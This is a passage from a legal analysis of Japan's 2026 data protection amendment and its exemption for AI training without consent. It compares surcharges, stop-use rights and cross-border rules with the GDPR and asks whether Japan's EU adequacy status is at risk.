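Even where the stop-use right applies, the person needs a ground for using it. One ground is that the business broke certain rules, such as the one requiring consent before giving personal data to a third party. The exemption makes this ground much less useful, because a business that meets the exemption's conditions is not breaking that rule. The 2020 amendment added another ground, which covers cases where a person's rights or legitimate interests are likely to be harmed, according to an official outline of the 2020 and 2021 amendments on the health ministry's website. A patient who merely dislikes the idea of AI training would probably not qualify, but she might if the developer keeps her name beside her diagnosis for no good reason. The business can still refuse if stopping would be very expensive or otherwise difficult, as long as it protects her in some other way.

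Japan has no general opt-out from the exemption. According to Watanabe's slides on the new law, the minister told the lower house that finding a public notice does not by itself entitle people to tell the supplier not to use their data. One expert witness wanted suppliers to offer an opt-out before sharing sensitive information, but the Diet did not add one. The notice may still help people use their right, introduced by the 2020 amendment, to ask a business for its records of transfers to third parties. The exemption does not seem to remove this right. A customer who finds her supermarket's notice could ask whether her own records were among those it shared.

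#### Children and facial data

The 2026 act adds two stop-use rights that don't depend on a violation or likely harm. One is for people under 16, whose parents or other legal representatives will normally make the request. The other covers facial recognition data, meaning the measurements software takes from a face to identify someone.

Both rights are in Article 35, so they should apply to data held under the exemption just as the older right to stop use does. If a learning app shared a 14-year-old's test results with an AI developer, her father could ask the app to stop sharing them and the developer to stop using them. The same limit would apply to scraped text about her.

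Businesses can refuse a child's request in some cases, for example if it would seriously disrupt the proper running of the business. They can also refuse if they originally acquired the data lawfully, an exception that an expert witness criticised. If that exception covers data acquired under the statistics exemption, the new right will give children little protection from AI training.

The right over facial data doesn't cover ordinary photographs, so it won't help someone whose holiday pictures end up in the training set of an image model. When someone covered by the right asks a shop to delete their record, the shop may have to scan their face again to find it. The government said a business may do this temporarily, but only to carry out the deletion.

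### Japan's surcharge and the GDPR's fines

The PPC will be able to impose the new surcharge (課徴金) for four kinds of conduct:

- giving personal information to someone who is likely to use it for illegal acts or unjust discrimination;
- acquiring personal information by deception or other improper means, or using information acquired that way;
- providing personal data to a third party without the required consent;
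- breaking the rules of the statistics exemption, for example by selling the data or using it for targeted advertising.

For the surcharge to apply, the business must also have failed to take due care to prevent the violation, the violation must affect more than 1,000 people, and the harm to their rights must be more than minor. The PPC then takes away the money or other benefits that the business received for the violation, or for agreeing to stop it. The surcharge is higher for repeat offenders and lower for businesses that report themselves. It won't apply to anything a business did before the main provisions take effect.

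Collecting sensitive information without consent is not on the list of violations that can lead to a surcharge. A developer that scrapes people's medical histories without publishing a notice breaks Article 20(2), but apparently owes no surcharge unless it used improper means. It can owe one, however, if it publishes a notice and then sells the same information to advertisers.

Under the amended act, the PPC can also order a business to tell people about a violation, and it can ask cloud and hosting companies to help stop one. Under the law now in force, a company that disobeys a PPC order risks a criminal fine of up to ¥100 million.

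Under Article 83 of the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its whole corporate group's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the basic rules, including those on lawful basis and individual rights. For breaches of more technical duties, such as security, the maximum is €10 million or 2%. Regulators consider how much the company gained, but can fine a company that gained nothing. The Court of Justice held in December 2023 that they must show the breach was intentional or negligent.

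#### One violation under both laws

Suppose a developer receives the loyalty-card records of 300,000 people to train a forecasting model, but sells them to an advertising company for €2 million instead. The developer's worldwide turnover is €900 million.

In Japan, the developer has broken the rules of the exemption. It did so deliberately, the sale affected far more than 1,000 people, and the harm is presumably more than minor. If it has no earlier surcharge and didn't report itself, it owes what it received:

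Surcharge = €2 million

If the same sale took place in the EU, the developer would have no lawful basis for it. The maximum fine would be:

The higher of €20 million and 4% × €900 million = €36 million

The EU figure is a ceiling, and the actual fine could be much lower, as Italy's annulled fine on OpenAI was. Changing the facts affects the two amounts in different ways:

| Change to the facts | Surcharge in Japan | Maximum GDPR fine |
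|---|---|---|
| No change | €2 million | €36 million |
| Turnover is €90 million | €2 million | €20 million |
| Turnover is €90 million and the price is €30 million | €30 million | €20 million |
| The records cover 900 people | None | €36 million |
| The developer gives the records away and gains nothing | None | €36 million |
| Hackers steal the records because security was poor | None | €18 million, or €36 million if the developer also broke a basic rule |

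In the third row, the surcharge exceeds the maximum GDPR fine because Japan sets no fixed limit and the sale brought in a third of the developer's turnover. This is unlikely for a large technology company, since few violations bring in more than 4% of its turnover.

The gain in the example is also unusually clear. If the developer had used the records to improve its own advertising software, the PPC would have to work out how much of the software's income came from them. Watanabe expects the gain to be the main point of dispute in practice.

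### Whether the surcharge is too weak

Critics in the Diet said that taking back a company's gains would not deter very large businesses, and some wanted fines linked to turnover, as in the GDPR. For example, if the PPC catches one in four companies that make a €2 million sale like the developer's, each company can expect to lose only €500,000 and keep €1.5 million. The penalty would have to be at least €8 million to cancel out the expected gain. Bad publicity and criminal penalties may add to the deterrent, but the surcharge alone leaves the sale profitable on average unless the PPC catches nearly everyone, which it will not do with a staff of about 240.

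The Communist Party objected most strongly that the surcharge does not cover security failures, which cause many of the most serious leaks. In 2014, for example, an engineer at a contractor for the education company Benesse copied tens of millions of customer records and sold them to list brokers. If this happened under the new law, Benesse would owe no surcharge for its poor security.

The government replied that security failures range from deliberate neglect to simple mistakes, so a surcharge for all of them would be too harsh. It also said that the amount a company had saved by neglecting security would be hard to calculate. The first point is weak, because the surcharge already requires a lack of due care and could have required a higher degree of fault for security failures. The second is a problem only because Japan chose to base the surcharge on gains. EU regulators can fine a company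 for poor security without knowing how much it saved.

The government said very large surcharges could discourage Japanese companies from using data. Because Japan had never had a surcharge in this field, it had to make a "small start" and would review the amounts and conditions every three years. The main provisions may not take effect until July 2028, so the first review could be as late as 2031. The upper house asked the government to keep reconsidering the amounts and conditions.

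The government also faced opposition from business, which Shimpo (新保) mentions in *個人情報保護法の制度的課題と令和 7 年改正に向けた考察*, an article written before the bill. A stronger surcharge might not have passed. But if the conditions exclude most violations, a limited surcharge will produce little evidence about whether companies need stronger penalties.

### Suing as a group

Few people will pay a lawyer to sue over one misused shopping record. In the EU, Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on their behalf. Since June 2023, a separate directive has required member states to let approved organisations seek injunctions and compensation for groups of consumers, including over GDPR violations.

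To get compensation, people must show that the violation harmed them, but the Court of Justice has held that the harm need not be serious. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for a Facebook user who had merely lost control of scraped data. If all 300,000 people in the loyalty-card example received that much, the developer would pay €30 million, 15 times what it earned from the sale. The total would depend on how many people a collective action covers. Dutch actions generally cover everyone affected in the Netherlands who doesn't opt out, while people in Germany have to register. If only 5% registered, the developer would pay €1.5 million, less than it earned.

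In Japan, a study group examined a similar system alongside the surcharge in 2024, according to *個人情報保護法のいわゆる３年ごと見直しについて* (2026), the PPC secretariat's summary of the review. The final act includes only the surcharge. Approved consumer organisations can already sue over matters such as unfair contract terms, and the government said it was still working out how privacy claims would fit into that system. Both houses of the Diet asked it to continue that work.

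Until then, people in Japan have to sue in their own names, alone or together, and the awards tend to be small. After the Benesse leak, the Osaka High Court awarded ¥1,000 (roughly €6) per person and the Tokyo High Court awarded ¥3,300 (roughly €20).

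## What happens when the data crosses borders

The statistics exemption changes only Japanese law. It can't give a European company a lawful basis for sharing data or stop European regulators from applying the GDPR to a company in Japan. A developer may therefore have to follow one law when it obtains data and another when it sells the finished model. The four cases that follow assume the exemption is already in force.

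### European customers' data in Japan

Suppose a travel agency in Lyon sends the bookings of 80,000 customers to a hotel group in Osaka, which uses them to prepare rooms. The hotel group then wants to train a model on the bookings to forecast demand, and later to give them to an AI developer in the same city.

The GDPR governs what the agency does. Under the EU's adequacy decision for Japan, the agency can send the data without a special transfer contract, but it still needs a lawful basis for the disclosure. For reserving rooms, it can rely on its contracts with its customers. Training a forecasting model isn't necessary to perform those contracts, so for that the agency would probably have to rely on legitimate interests, which can include the hotel group's interest as a third party. It would have to pass the balancing test and tell customers who will receive their data. If it collected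 the data only for bookings, it would also have to show that training is a compatible purpose. To share a booking that mentions a guest's kidney disease, it would need an Article 9 exception as well.

Once the records reach Osaka, the hotel group has to follow the APPI and the Supplementary Rules, which the PPC adopted in June 2018 to bridge differences between the APPI and the GDPR. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/419* (2019), the adequacy decision, includes these rules as an annex. The PPC can enforce them, and people in the EU can rely on them in Japanese courts, but they apply only to data sent under the adequacy decision. If the agency used the EU's standard contractual clauses instead, the extra protection would come from the contract.

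#### The five rules

One rule adds sex life, sexual orientation and trade union membership to the APPI's list of sensitive data. If two men book a honeymoon suite through the Lyon agency, the hotel group has to treat the booking as sensitive data, as it would a medical history. But the exemption lets businesses share medical histories without consent, so this rule alone would not stop the hotel group from sharing the booking with the AI developer.

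The rule on original purpose is a bigger obstacle. The hotel group must confirm and record the purpose for which it received the data, and keep its use within that purpose. Anyone in Japan who receives the records from the hotel group must do the same. If the agency sent the records only to arrange stays, the hotel group can't decide on its own to use them for training. It could ask the guests for consent, or it could ask the agency to provide the records again for training, which the agency would have to justify under the GDPR.

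The exemption lifts the APPI's purpose limit only for sharing data, so it doesn't help the hotel group train its own model. The exemption could conflict with this rule only when the group gives the records to the AI developer.

A third rule covers onward transfer, meaning sending EU data from Japan to another country. If the hotel group wanted to use a developer in California, it would normally have three options:

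- get the guests' consent after telling them about the destination country, its data protection law and the developer's safeguards;
- choose a developer in a country whose protection the PPC has recognised as equivalent;
- bind the developer, by contract or through rules within a corporate group, to protection equivalent to the APPI and the Supplementary Rules.

The second option doesn't work for California. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023), a review of how the adequacy decision was working, the PPC had recognised only the EU and the United Kingdom and had no plans to add others. Most companies used contracts, although the PPC had published no model clauses.

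The developer couldn't rely on certification under the Cross-Border Privacy Rules either, a scheme run by the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. Japanese law generally accepts this certification for transfers abroad, but the Supplementary Rules exclude it for EU data because the scheme creates no binding obligation between the sender and the recipient and sets a lower standard of protection.

The remaining two rules cover data with identifying details removed. Under the APPI, a company can call data anonymised even if someone could still reverse the process. For EU data, the company must make the process irreversible for everyone, including by deleting its record of how it altered the data. Without this requirement, a Japanese company could avoid most of the APPI's rules by calling data anonymised even when the GDPR still protects it.

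#### Pseudonymised data since 2023

The rule on pseudonymised data is the newest and the closest to the statistics exemption. A 2020 amendment to the APPI created the category "pseudonymized personal information". A company that removes identifying details to the required standard may use the remaining data for new purposes without consent. It doesn't have to answer requests for access to that data or report leaks of it. But it may not re-identify anyone, use the data to contact people, or, with narrow exceptions such as contractors, give it to third parties.

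The PPC told the Commission that the Diet essentially meant this category for statistics, but the act contained no such limit. The PPC therefore added one for EU data on 15 March 2023, and it took effect on 1 April. The European Commission's *first review of the functioning of the adequacy decision for Japan* (2023) describes two changes:

- companies may use pseudonymised EU data only for statistical purposes, to produce aggregate data, and may not use the results to support measures or decisions about a particular person;
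- the data always counts as personal information under the APPI, even when a company that holds it can't identify anyone.

The 2023 revision therefore restricts pseudonymised EU data to statistics, which it defines almost exactly as European law does. The hotel group could use this route to count how many French guests come in each week of the year without waiting for the new exemption, but not to train a model that decides which guests get a discount. Using it to train a chatbot would also be doubtful, because a model that writes text is not aggregate data in any ordinary sense.

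The limit covers only data that a company has chosen to handle under this special category. If the hotel group replaces names with codes only as a security measure, the records remain ordinary personal data. The rule on original purpose then applies instead, and statistics might fall outside that purpose.

#### Whether the exemption overrides the Supplementary Rules

The hotel group might argue that it can use the exemption anyway. An act of the Diet ranks above rules made by the PPC, and this act sets aside Article 18, the APPI's general purpose limit, for sharing under the exemption. The Supplementary Rule on original purpose works through that limit, so without it the rule arguably doesn't restrict the sharing.

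The stronger argument seems to be that the Supplementary Rules still restrict the use of EU data despite the exemption. The PPC made these rules under Article 6 of the APPI, together with a Cabinet decision, to give EU data more protection than the act requires. The exemption permits companies to share data but doesn't require them to, so they can comply with both by leaving EU data out. In 2023, the PPC also narrowed, for EU data, a freedom that the act gave to every company. If a Supplementary Rule could do that, an older one should be able to limit a freedom added to the act later.

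The PPC's statements support this view but don't settle it. In May 2025, the PPC's secretariat said in a set of slides that companies must follow the Supplementary Rules, in addition to the ordinary law, for data received from the EU or the United Kingdom under an adequacy decision. The secretariat outlined the planned exemption in the same slides but didn't explain how it would interact with those rules. The PPC could explain this in its guidelines, or add a Supplementary Rule on the exemption, as it did for pseudonymised data.

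Until then, the hotel group would be wise not to share the agency's records under the exemption unless the agency sent them for that purpose. To exclude them, it has to know which records came from Europe. The PPC told the Commission that Japanese companies either keep EU data separate or apply the stricter rules to all their data. Both are harder in AI development, where the benefit often comes from combining records, and a dataset of two million guests may not show which 80,000 came through Lyon.

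It is also unclear how well the PPC would detect a mistake. By the time of the 2023 review, it had received no complaints about the Supplementary Rules and had opened no investigations. Companies may have been complying, but guests in France can't complain about a use of their data that they don't know about. The PPC said it was considering random checks, which the Commission encouraged.

### European posts scraped from Japan

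Suppose a developer in Osaka copies 15 years of posts from Dutch home repair forums to improve a translation app that it sells only in Japan. The APPI applies because the developer is in Japan, regardless of the posters' nationality. The exemption would let the developer collect public sensitive information from the posts without consent, subject to the usual conditions.

Whether the GDPR also applies depends on Article 3, which covers three main situations:

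- an organisation processes data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, even if the computers are elsewhere;
- an organisation outside the EU offers goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU, and the processing relates to that offer;
- an organisation outside the EU monitors how people behave within the EU, and the processing relates to that monitoring.

Whether the GDPR applies to a company outside the EU depends partly on where people are, not on their citizenship. The GDPR can protect a Japanese student in Utrecht from a company in Osaka, but it doesn't normally protect a Dutch engineer living in Kobe from the same company.

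The translation developer has no EU office and no European customers, so the GDPR applies only if its scraping counts as monitoring. Under Recital 24, the test is whether a company tracks people online, including by profiling them afterwards. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands applied the GDPR to Clearview AI, an American company that scraped photographs of faces from the web and let police search them. Clearview built a record for each face. A developer that learns how Dutch people describe a leaking tap has no interest in any particular person, so it has a good argument that it isn't monitoring anyone. The argument is weaker if the developer keeps usernames and sorts each member's posts by date.

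Small changes to the developer's business could bring it within the GDPR:

| Change to the facts | Does the GDPR apply to the developer? |
|---|---|
| The app is sold only in Japan, and the developer removes usernames | Probably not |
| A few people in the Netherlands find the Japanese website and use it | Probably not, because a website that people can merely open is not an offer to them |
| The developer advertises the app in Dutch and charges in euros | Yes, for the app and probably for the training |
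| The developer sells reports on what individual forum members own and buy | Probably, because it is monitoring them |
| The developer opens an Amsterdam office that runs the European side of the app | Yes, for processing connected with that office's work |

The developer in the third row might argue that it finished training before it had any European customers. That could matter for the original scraping, but would not help with posts the developer still holds and uses to improve the app. Italy's Garante treated ChatGPT's training data as subject to the GDPR in 2023, when OpenAI offered the service in Italy but had no recognised EU office.

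If the GDPR applies to a Japanese developer with no establishment in the EU, the developer has to justify its scraping just as an EU competitor does, whatever Japanese law allows. It usually also has to appoint a representative in the EU, and it has no lead data protection authority to deal with.

The Supplementary Rules cover data that someone in the EU has sent to Japan under the adequacy decision, so they probably don't apply to the posts, which the developer scraped itself. If the developer bought a copy from the forum's owner instead, the owner would need a lawful basis for the sale, and the rule on original purpose would apply. The same post may therefore have more protection in Japan if the developer buys it than if it scrapes it.

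### Japanese patients' records sent abroad

If a hospital group in Osaka gives its scans to an AI developer in California to train a model for finding tumours, the APPI governs the disclosure. Japan's criminal law on medical confidentiality also applies, regardless of the exemption.

Article 28 of the present APPI requires consent to a transfer abroad, unless an exception applies. One exception covers transfers where a contract or other arrangement keeps the recipient's data protection equivalent to the APPI's. But a hospital that uses this exception still has to comply with Article 27, the ordinary rule on giving data to third parties. It therefore needs the patients' consent unless the developer is only a contractor.

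The exemption removes the ordinary consent requirement but still requires equivalent protection. According to Watanabe, a foreign recipient can receive data under Article 30-2(5) only if it has arrangements in place to provide that protection. Article 30-2(13) then requires continuing measures to maintain the protection and the publication of information about those measures.

Paragraph 13 also disapplies Article 28(3), which might look like a relaxation. Article 28(3) requires a business that relies on equivalent protection to make sure the protection continues and to give people information about it on request. Under the PPC's rules, the sender must check about once a year whether the recipient is keeping its promises and whether foreign laws might prevent it from doing so. If the protection breaks down and the sender can't restore it, the sender must stop sending data.

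Paragraph 13 seems to replace the duty to tell patients about a transfer on request with a duty to publish information about it. This could help patients, who can't ask about a transfer they have never heard of. But an answer on request has to cover the agreement, the destination country, any problematic laws there and how often the sender checks on the recipient. A short public notice would tell patients less, so whether they end up better informed depends on what the PPC requires companies to publish.

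The exemption will make it easier to send records abroad. It lets the hospital group give identifiable scans to an independent developer in California without consent, which it previously could not do unless another exception applied. The government told the Diet that the exemption does not relax the existing rules on cross-border transfers, and this is broadly right about the protection a foreign recipient must offer.

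The government was also answering a narrower question, about AI training on cloud computers overseas. If a developer in Osaka lawfully receives the scans and then uses an American cloud service to train on them, the exemption covers receiving the scans but doesn't excuse the developer from the transfer rules when using the cloud service. The government said that where a foreign government might gain access to the data, the developer needs either informed consent or contracts and supervision that can control the risk.

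This assurance has a gap. The PPC has long accepted that storing data in the cloud is not a transfer if the provider doesn't handle the personal data, for example because the contract forbids it and access controls prevent it. Article 28 then doesn't apply, though the customer must still keep the data secure. Watanabe warns that companies can't safely rely on this "cloud exception" if the provider can analyse the data or has a contractual right to reuse it. The exception is more likely to cover a provider that only stores data it can't access than one that helps to train the model.

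The result therefore depends on where the developer is and what arrangements it has:

| Who receives the scans | Japanese law | Other law |
|---|---|---|
| A developer in California with equivalent protection | The exemption can apply, with the extra duties in Article 30-2(13) | American federal and state law |
| A developer in California without it | The exemption is unavailable, so the hospital normally needs consent under Article 28 | American federal and state law |
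| A developer in Osaka that trains on an American cloud | The exemption can cover the sharing; Article 28 covers the cloud unless the provider doesn't handle the data | American law may let authorities demand data from the provider |
| A developer in Lyon | The exemption can apply, probably without the extra duties because the PPC recognises EU protection | The GDPR |

Because the developer in Lyon is established in the EU, the GDPR covers its use of the scans even though all the patients live in Japan. The developer needs a lawful basis and an Article 9 exception, and the Japanese exemption supplies neither. A hospital in Osaka could therefore lawfully share scans with a European partner that cannot lawfully train on them.

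If the developer in California has no customers in Japan, the APPI may not bind it. Even if the act applies, the PPC can't easily inspect an office in San Francisco. Patients would depend heavily on the hospital's contract with the developer and on the hospital's willingness to enforce it.

#### A possible duty to notify the government

Kyodo News reported in October 2026 that the Japanese government planned to require organisations with large amounts of data to notify it before giving sensitive personal data to third parties, according to the Thai news site RYT9. The government would do this by amending the economic security law, which took effect in 2022, and aims to submit a bill to the Diet's ordinary session in 2027.

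The plan responds to fears that hostile actors abroad could use AI to search large datasets for material they could use for surveillance or blackmail, including material about important decision-makers. It would cover medical histories, location data, fingerprints, facial recognition data, genetic data and financial transactions. The duty would depend on how much data an organisation holds, and would probably affect several hundred organisations, including banks and hospitals. The plan would also cover storing data with an outside cloud service or data centre, so it could reach arrangements that the cloud exception exempts from Article 28.

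The government is also considering a system for approving or refusing transfers, mainly on national security grounds. An expert panel was due to start discussing the scheme and its penalties later in October. The report describes a duty to notify the government before sharing data with any third party, foreign or domestic, so the hospital group might have to give notice even if its partner is in Osaka.

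If the Diet passes such a law, the hospital group could be exempt from the APPI's consent requirement and still have to wait for the government's approval. During the debates on the exemption, the government rejected the idea of reviewing AI projects in advance to protect privacy. It now seems more willing to consider advance reviews for national security. Such a review might stop a transfer to a hostile state, but it wouldn't necessarily cover whether the developer needs the patients' names.

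### A Japanese model sold in Europe

In the last case, a developer in Osaka trains a customer service model on complaints that a Japanese supermarket shared under the exemption, then sells the model to a clothing retailer in Lyon.

The APPI governs the sharing and the training. The GDPR probably doesn't apply to either, because the developer has no EU establishment and the complaints came from shoppers in Japan. Selling the model in France later doesn't change that, because the shoppers were not in the EU. The retailer therefore doesn't have to worry that the training broke the GDPR, though it would have to if the developer had scraped French forums for a product aimed at France.

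The GDPR applies to what the retailer does with the model. If the model can reproduce an Osaka shopper's phone number, the retailer may be processing her personal data in Lyon, which requires a lawful basis. The retailer can't rely on the model counting as statistics in Japan, because a European regulator would apply its own test of whether the model is anonymous and would treat the PPC's view as evidence at most.

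If the French regulator showed that users could easily extract shoppers' details from the model, Japan's PPC might also ask whether the developer had ever been creating statistics. The developer might avoid a surcharge if it had taken reasonable technical measures, but it would still have to explain why it was selling the model.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply whether or not the training data is personal. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market generally has to publish a summary of the content used to train it, wherever the training took place. A large language model would count as general-purpose, but a forecasting model for supermarkets normally would not.

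The retailer can keep its customers' messages in France by running the model on its own computers. If the developer instead runs the model in Osaka as an online service, sending it a message that identifies a customer transfers personal data to Japan. The retailer can rely on the adequacy decision for the transfer, but it also needs a lawful basis for the processing and a contract that limits the developer to providing the service.

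The developer would probably like to train its next model on those messages. The Supplementary Rules would limit it to the purpose for which the retailer sent them, and the new Article 30-3 of the APPI would bar it, as a contractor, from using them for its own purposes. It could ask the retailer to share the messages for training as well, but the retailer would then have to justify that disclosure under the GDPR, as the travel agency did.

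## Whether Japan could lose its EU adequacy status

A travel agency in Lyon can send bookings to Osaka without a special transfer contract because the European Commission decided in 2019 that Japan protects personal data adequately. The Commission can withdraw that decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can strike it down. The statistics exemption probably won't lead to either outcome. It is more likely to lead to an extra rule for European data, or to slow the talks on extending the decision to universities and public bodies.

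### What "adequate" means

Article 45 of the GDPR allows personal data to leave the EU for any country whose data protection the Commission has found adequate. In *Explaining data adequacy*, Rijo (2026) groups the factors the Commission must consider into three: the country's law, including government access to data and the remedies open to individuals; whether it has an independent regulator that functions effectively; and its international commitments.

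In October 2015, the Court of Justice held that a country's data protection is adequate only if it is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The country may use different means, as long as they work in practice. Max Schrems had started the case over Facebook's transfers to the United States, and the Court struck down Safe Harbor, the scheme under which American companies had been receiving European data. In July 2020, in a second Schrems case, it struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, because American surveillance powers were disproportionate and Europeans had too little redress.

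Under this standard, Japan doesn't need six lawful bases or a balancing test. A difference between the APPI and the GDPR matters only if Japanese law as a whole, with its extra rules for European data, protects people substantially less well. In guidance on adequacy that the EDPB endorsed in 2018, EU regulators said they expect clear grounds for lawful processing, a right to object on compelling grounds, and stricter requirements for sensitive data, such as explicit consent or additional security measures.

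To adopt an adequacy decision, the Commission publishes a draft, gets a nonbinding opinion from the EDPB and puts the text to a vote of member state representatives. This can be quick. According to Rijo, the Commission asked for the EDPB's opinion on Brazil on 5 September 2025 and adopted the decision on 26 January 2026, less than five months later.

The Commission must then monitor the country and review the decision at least every four years. If protection is no longer adequate, Article 45(5) requires the Commission to repeal, amend or suspend the decision as far as necessary, and Article 45(6) requires it to consult the country about a remedy. A repeal is not retroactive, and companies can still use other transfer tools. The Lyon agency could keep sending bookings to Osaka, but it would have to sign the EU's standard contractual clauses with the hotel group and assess whether Japanese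 law undermines them.

### The 2019 decision and its first review

The decision on Japan covers data sent from the EU to businesses that are subject to the APPI and the Supplementary Rules. It doesn't cover public bodies. It also excludes universities when they handle data for research, and press, religious and political organisations when they handle data for their journalistic, religious or political work, because the APPI exempted these uses from its main duties in 2019. Japan recognised the EU's protection in return at the same time.

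The first review was due after two years. The two sides met in October 2021, with three EDPB representatives on the European team. The European Commission did not report until April 2023, after further exchanges about the APPI's new category of pseudonymised information. It concluded that Japan's protection was still adequate and that the two systems had moved closer together. Japan had introduced a duty to report data breaches, strengthened individual rights and put public bodies under the same law and regulator as companies. Some of the Supplementary Rules, those on short-term data and on informed consent to foreign transfers, now covered everyone's data.

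The Commission's criticisms were mostly about practice. The PPC had relied more on guidance and advice than on binding orders. Its inquiry line for people in Europe was advertised as available in "Japanese only", although English help existed. None of this affected the Commission's conclusion, and it proposed holding reviews every four years instead of every two.

The next review is therefore due in about April 2027, when the exemption may still be more than a year from taking effect and the PPC may not have finished its rules. But these reviews tend to run late. Japan's first review finished about two years behind schedule, and South Korea's, due in December 2024, finished in July 2026. A similar delay would let the Commission examine the final rules, though probably not how companies use them.

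### Universities, public bodies and Horizon Europe

Since 2023 the two sides have been discussing whether to extend the decision to the areas it does not cover. They made this a priority at their summit in July 2025. The European Commission's *Joint press statement by Commissioner Michael McGrath and TEZUKA Satoru* (2025), issued with the PPC's chairperson on 18 September, announced the "successful conclusion of the talks on academia and research". The two sides agreed to intensify the talks on the public sector and review progress by the end of the year.

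The extension to academia is further off than the headline of MLex's *Japan, EU data-protection chiefs agree to expand data-flow arrangement to academia* (2025) might suggest. Finishing the talks doesn't change the adequacy decision, because the Commission still has to publish a draft, consult the EDPB and get the member states' approval.

The PPC prepared for that step. e-Gov Data Portal's *資料1-1 EUの十分性認定の対象範囲の拡大への対応について* (2025), an October catalogue entry, records a PPC paper on how to respond to the wider scope of the EU's adequacy decision. According to the PPC's review sheet for its international work, officials discussed progress on the public sector with the Commission's justice department in December. The sheet lists no result.

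The Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC, 2026) still described an early conclusion of the talks as "a top priority" in the strategy it adopted on 1 April 2026, and it listed academia as well as the public sector. The extension does not appear to have taken effect by December 2026. The PPC has been holding similar talks with the United Kingdom since August 2024, and the two governments had aimed to have the UK extension in place by spring 2026.

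The gap for universities is more inconvenient now that Japan has joined Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Japan became an associated country on 30 July, according to EUbusiness' *Japan officially joins EU's Horizon Europe research programme* (2026). Its researchers can now lead projects and receive EU funding under Pillar II, a €52.4 billion part of the programme that includes health and digital research.

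Suppose a hospital in Lyon, a university in Osaka and a Japanese software company win funding for a cancer project. The hospital can send patients' scans to the company under the adequacy decision if it has a lawful basis and an Article 9 exception. It needs another transfer tool, such as the standard contractual clauses, to send the same scans to the university for research. Extending the decision to cover such transfers would remove that requirement.

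Japan's entry into Horizon Europe therefore gives both sides a practical reason to finish the extension, and would make a complete loss of adequacy more disruptive. It isn't evidence that the Commission has approved the statistics exemption. Japan joined 20 days after the Diet passed the amendment, but it had first expressed interest in April 2022, according to the European Parliament, and negotiations ended in December 2025.

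### What the authorities have said about the amendment

Neither the Commission nor the EDPB appears to have published a view on the 2026 amendment, and the PPC doesn't appear to have explained publicly how the exemption affects adequacy. The EDPB sent the Commission at least three letters in 2026 that it classed under adequacy, but their titles refer to American entry conditions, registration rules for international charities and a judgment of the US Supreme Court.

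The EDPB's *Statement 2/2026 on the first review* (2026) is about South Korea. The downloadable file's name contains "japan", apparently by mistake, which might mislead a reader searching for an EDPB opinion on Japan.

The lack of public comment is weak evidence of what officials are saying in private. Under the 2019 decision, the Commission expects Japan to inform it of material changes to the law. The PPC also consulted the Commission when it adapted the Supplementary Rules to the amendments of 2020 and 2021. The two have probably discussed an exemption whose stated main purpose is data sharing without consent.

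Both houses of the Diet considered the GDPR but made different requests in their resolutions, which Watanabe reprints in full. In the second item of its resolution, the lower house asks the government to keep the law consistent with the GDPR and other foreign systems, and to avoid unduly discouraging research and business, including AI development. The upper house shares the concern about discouraging AI but adds that individuals' rights must be properly protected. It asks for consistency specifically in the meaning of statistics creation.

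The lower house's text could support a permissive reading, because the GDPR also allows some AI training without consent. The upper house's text points towards the European definition of statistical purposes, which excludes results used for decisions about particular people. Adopting that definition for everyone would remove most of the conflict with the GDPR's treatment of statistics, but would make the exemption much less useful to hospitals and employers. The PPC could also adopt the definition only for data from the EU, as it did for pseudonymised information in 2023.

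### The case that the exemption endangers adequacy

A critic could argue that Japan no longer offers essentially equivalent protection because the exemption:

- lets companies share sensitive data without consent;
- doesn't require them to weigh each project against people's interests;
- gives people little power to object;
- carries weak penalties for misuse.

Each of these describes a real difference from the GDPR, but the Commission found Japan adequate in 2019, when some of the differences were larger.

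| | Japan in 2019 | Japan once the main provisions apply |
|---|---|---|
| Consent for sharing sensitive data | Required, with exceptions | Not required for statistics creation |
| Weighing of interests in each case | Not generally required | Not generally required |
| Right to make a business stop using data | Only if it had broken certain rules | Also if harm is likely, and in more cases for under-16s and facial data |
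| Maximum criminal fine for a company that disobeyed a PPC order | ¥300,000 | ¥100 million, the limit since 2020 |
| Financial penalty that the PPC can impose itself | None | The surcharge |

#### Sensitive data without consent

The critic's best point is consent for sensitive data, the only protection in the table that has become weaker. In 2019 the APPI protected medical histories mainly by requiring consent before a business acquired or shared them. Under the exemption, a Japanese company could tell an AI developer that a French guest has kidney disease, and neither would have to notify her individually. A European company could not disclose this on the basis of legitimate interests alone.

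The exemption's limits on purpose, reuse and security are at least comparable to the safeguards the GDPR requires in EU or national laws that allow sensitive data to be used for statistics without consent. But the exemption is much broader than a typical European law of this kind, because it covers every industry and includes commercial AI models.

The protection for European data is a better answer. If the Supplementary Rules still apply, the hotel group could share the guest's booking for training only if the Lyon agency had sent it for that purpose. The agency would have had to justify doing so under the GDPR. European law would then have governed the decision to share information about her illness for training, whatever Japanese law permits for Japanese patients.

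This depends on the Supplementary Rules prevailing over the exemption. That is the better reading, but the PPC has not confirmed it. If the PPC decided that the exemption prevails, the critic's first premise would be much stronger, because a company in Japan could give a European's medical record to an AI developer for a purpose that nobody in Europe had assessed.

The half of the exemption that covers scraping matters less for adequacy. A Japanese developer that copies public posts from the web doesn't rely on the adequacy decision, so repealing the decision wouldn't stop the copying.

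#### No case-by-case balancing

When the Commission accepted Japan's system in 2019, the APPI was built on stated purposes and consent and had no equivalent of the GDPR's balancing test. Supporters of the exemption can also argue that the Diet and the PPC are balancing the interests in advance, for whole classes of activity. European legislators do this too, for example when they require banks to keep records about their customers.

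Requiring consent gave people in Japan some of the protection that the balancing test gives people in Europe. A patient who objected to an AI project could refuse to let the hospital share her records, even though nobody had to weigh her interests. The exemption removes her ability to refuse without adding another individual protection. How serious this is will depend on the PPC's list of low-risk activities. If the list excludes models meant for judging individuals, that general rule will provide much of the protection that a balancing test would. It would be hard to describe the list as a balance of interests if it allowed almost any training.

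#### Weak rights to object

People in Japan have more ways to object to the use of their data than they had in 2019. The European Commission welcomed the earlier improvements in its 2023 review, and the 2026 act adds more for children and for facial data. It would therefore be odd for the Commission to decide now that the rights it accepted in 2019 had become too weak.

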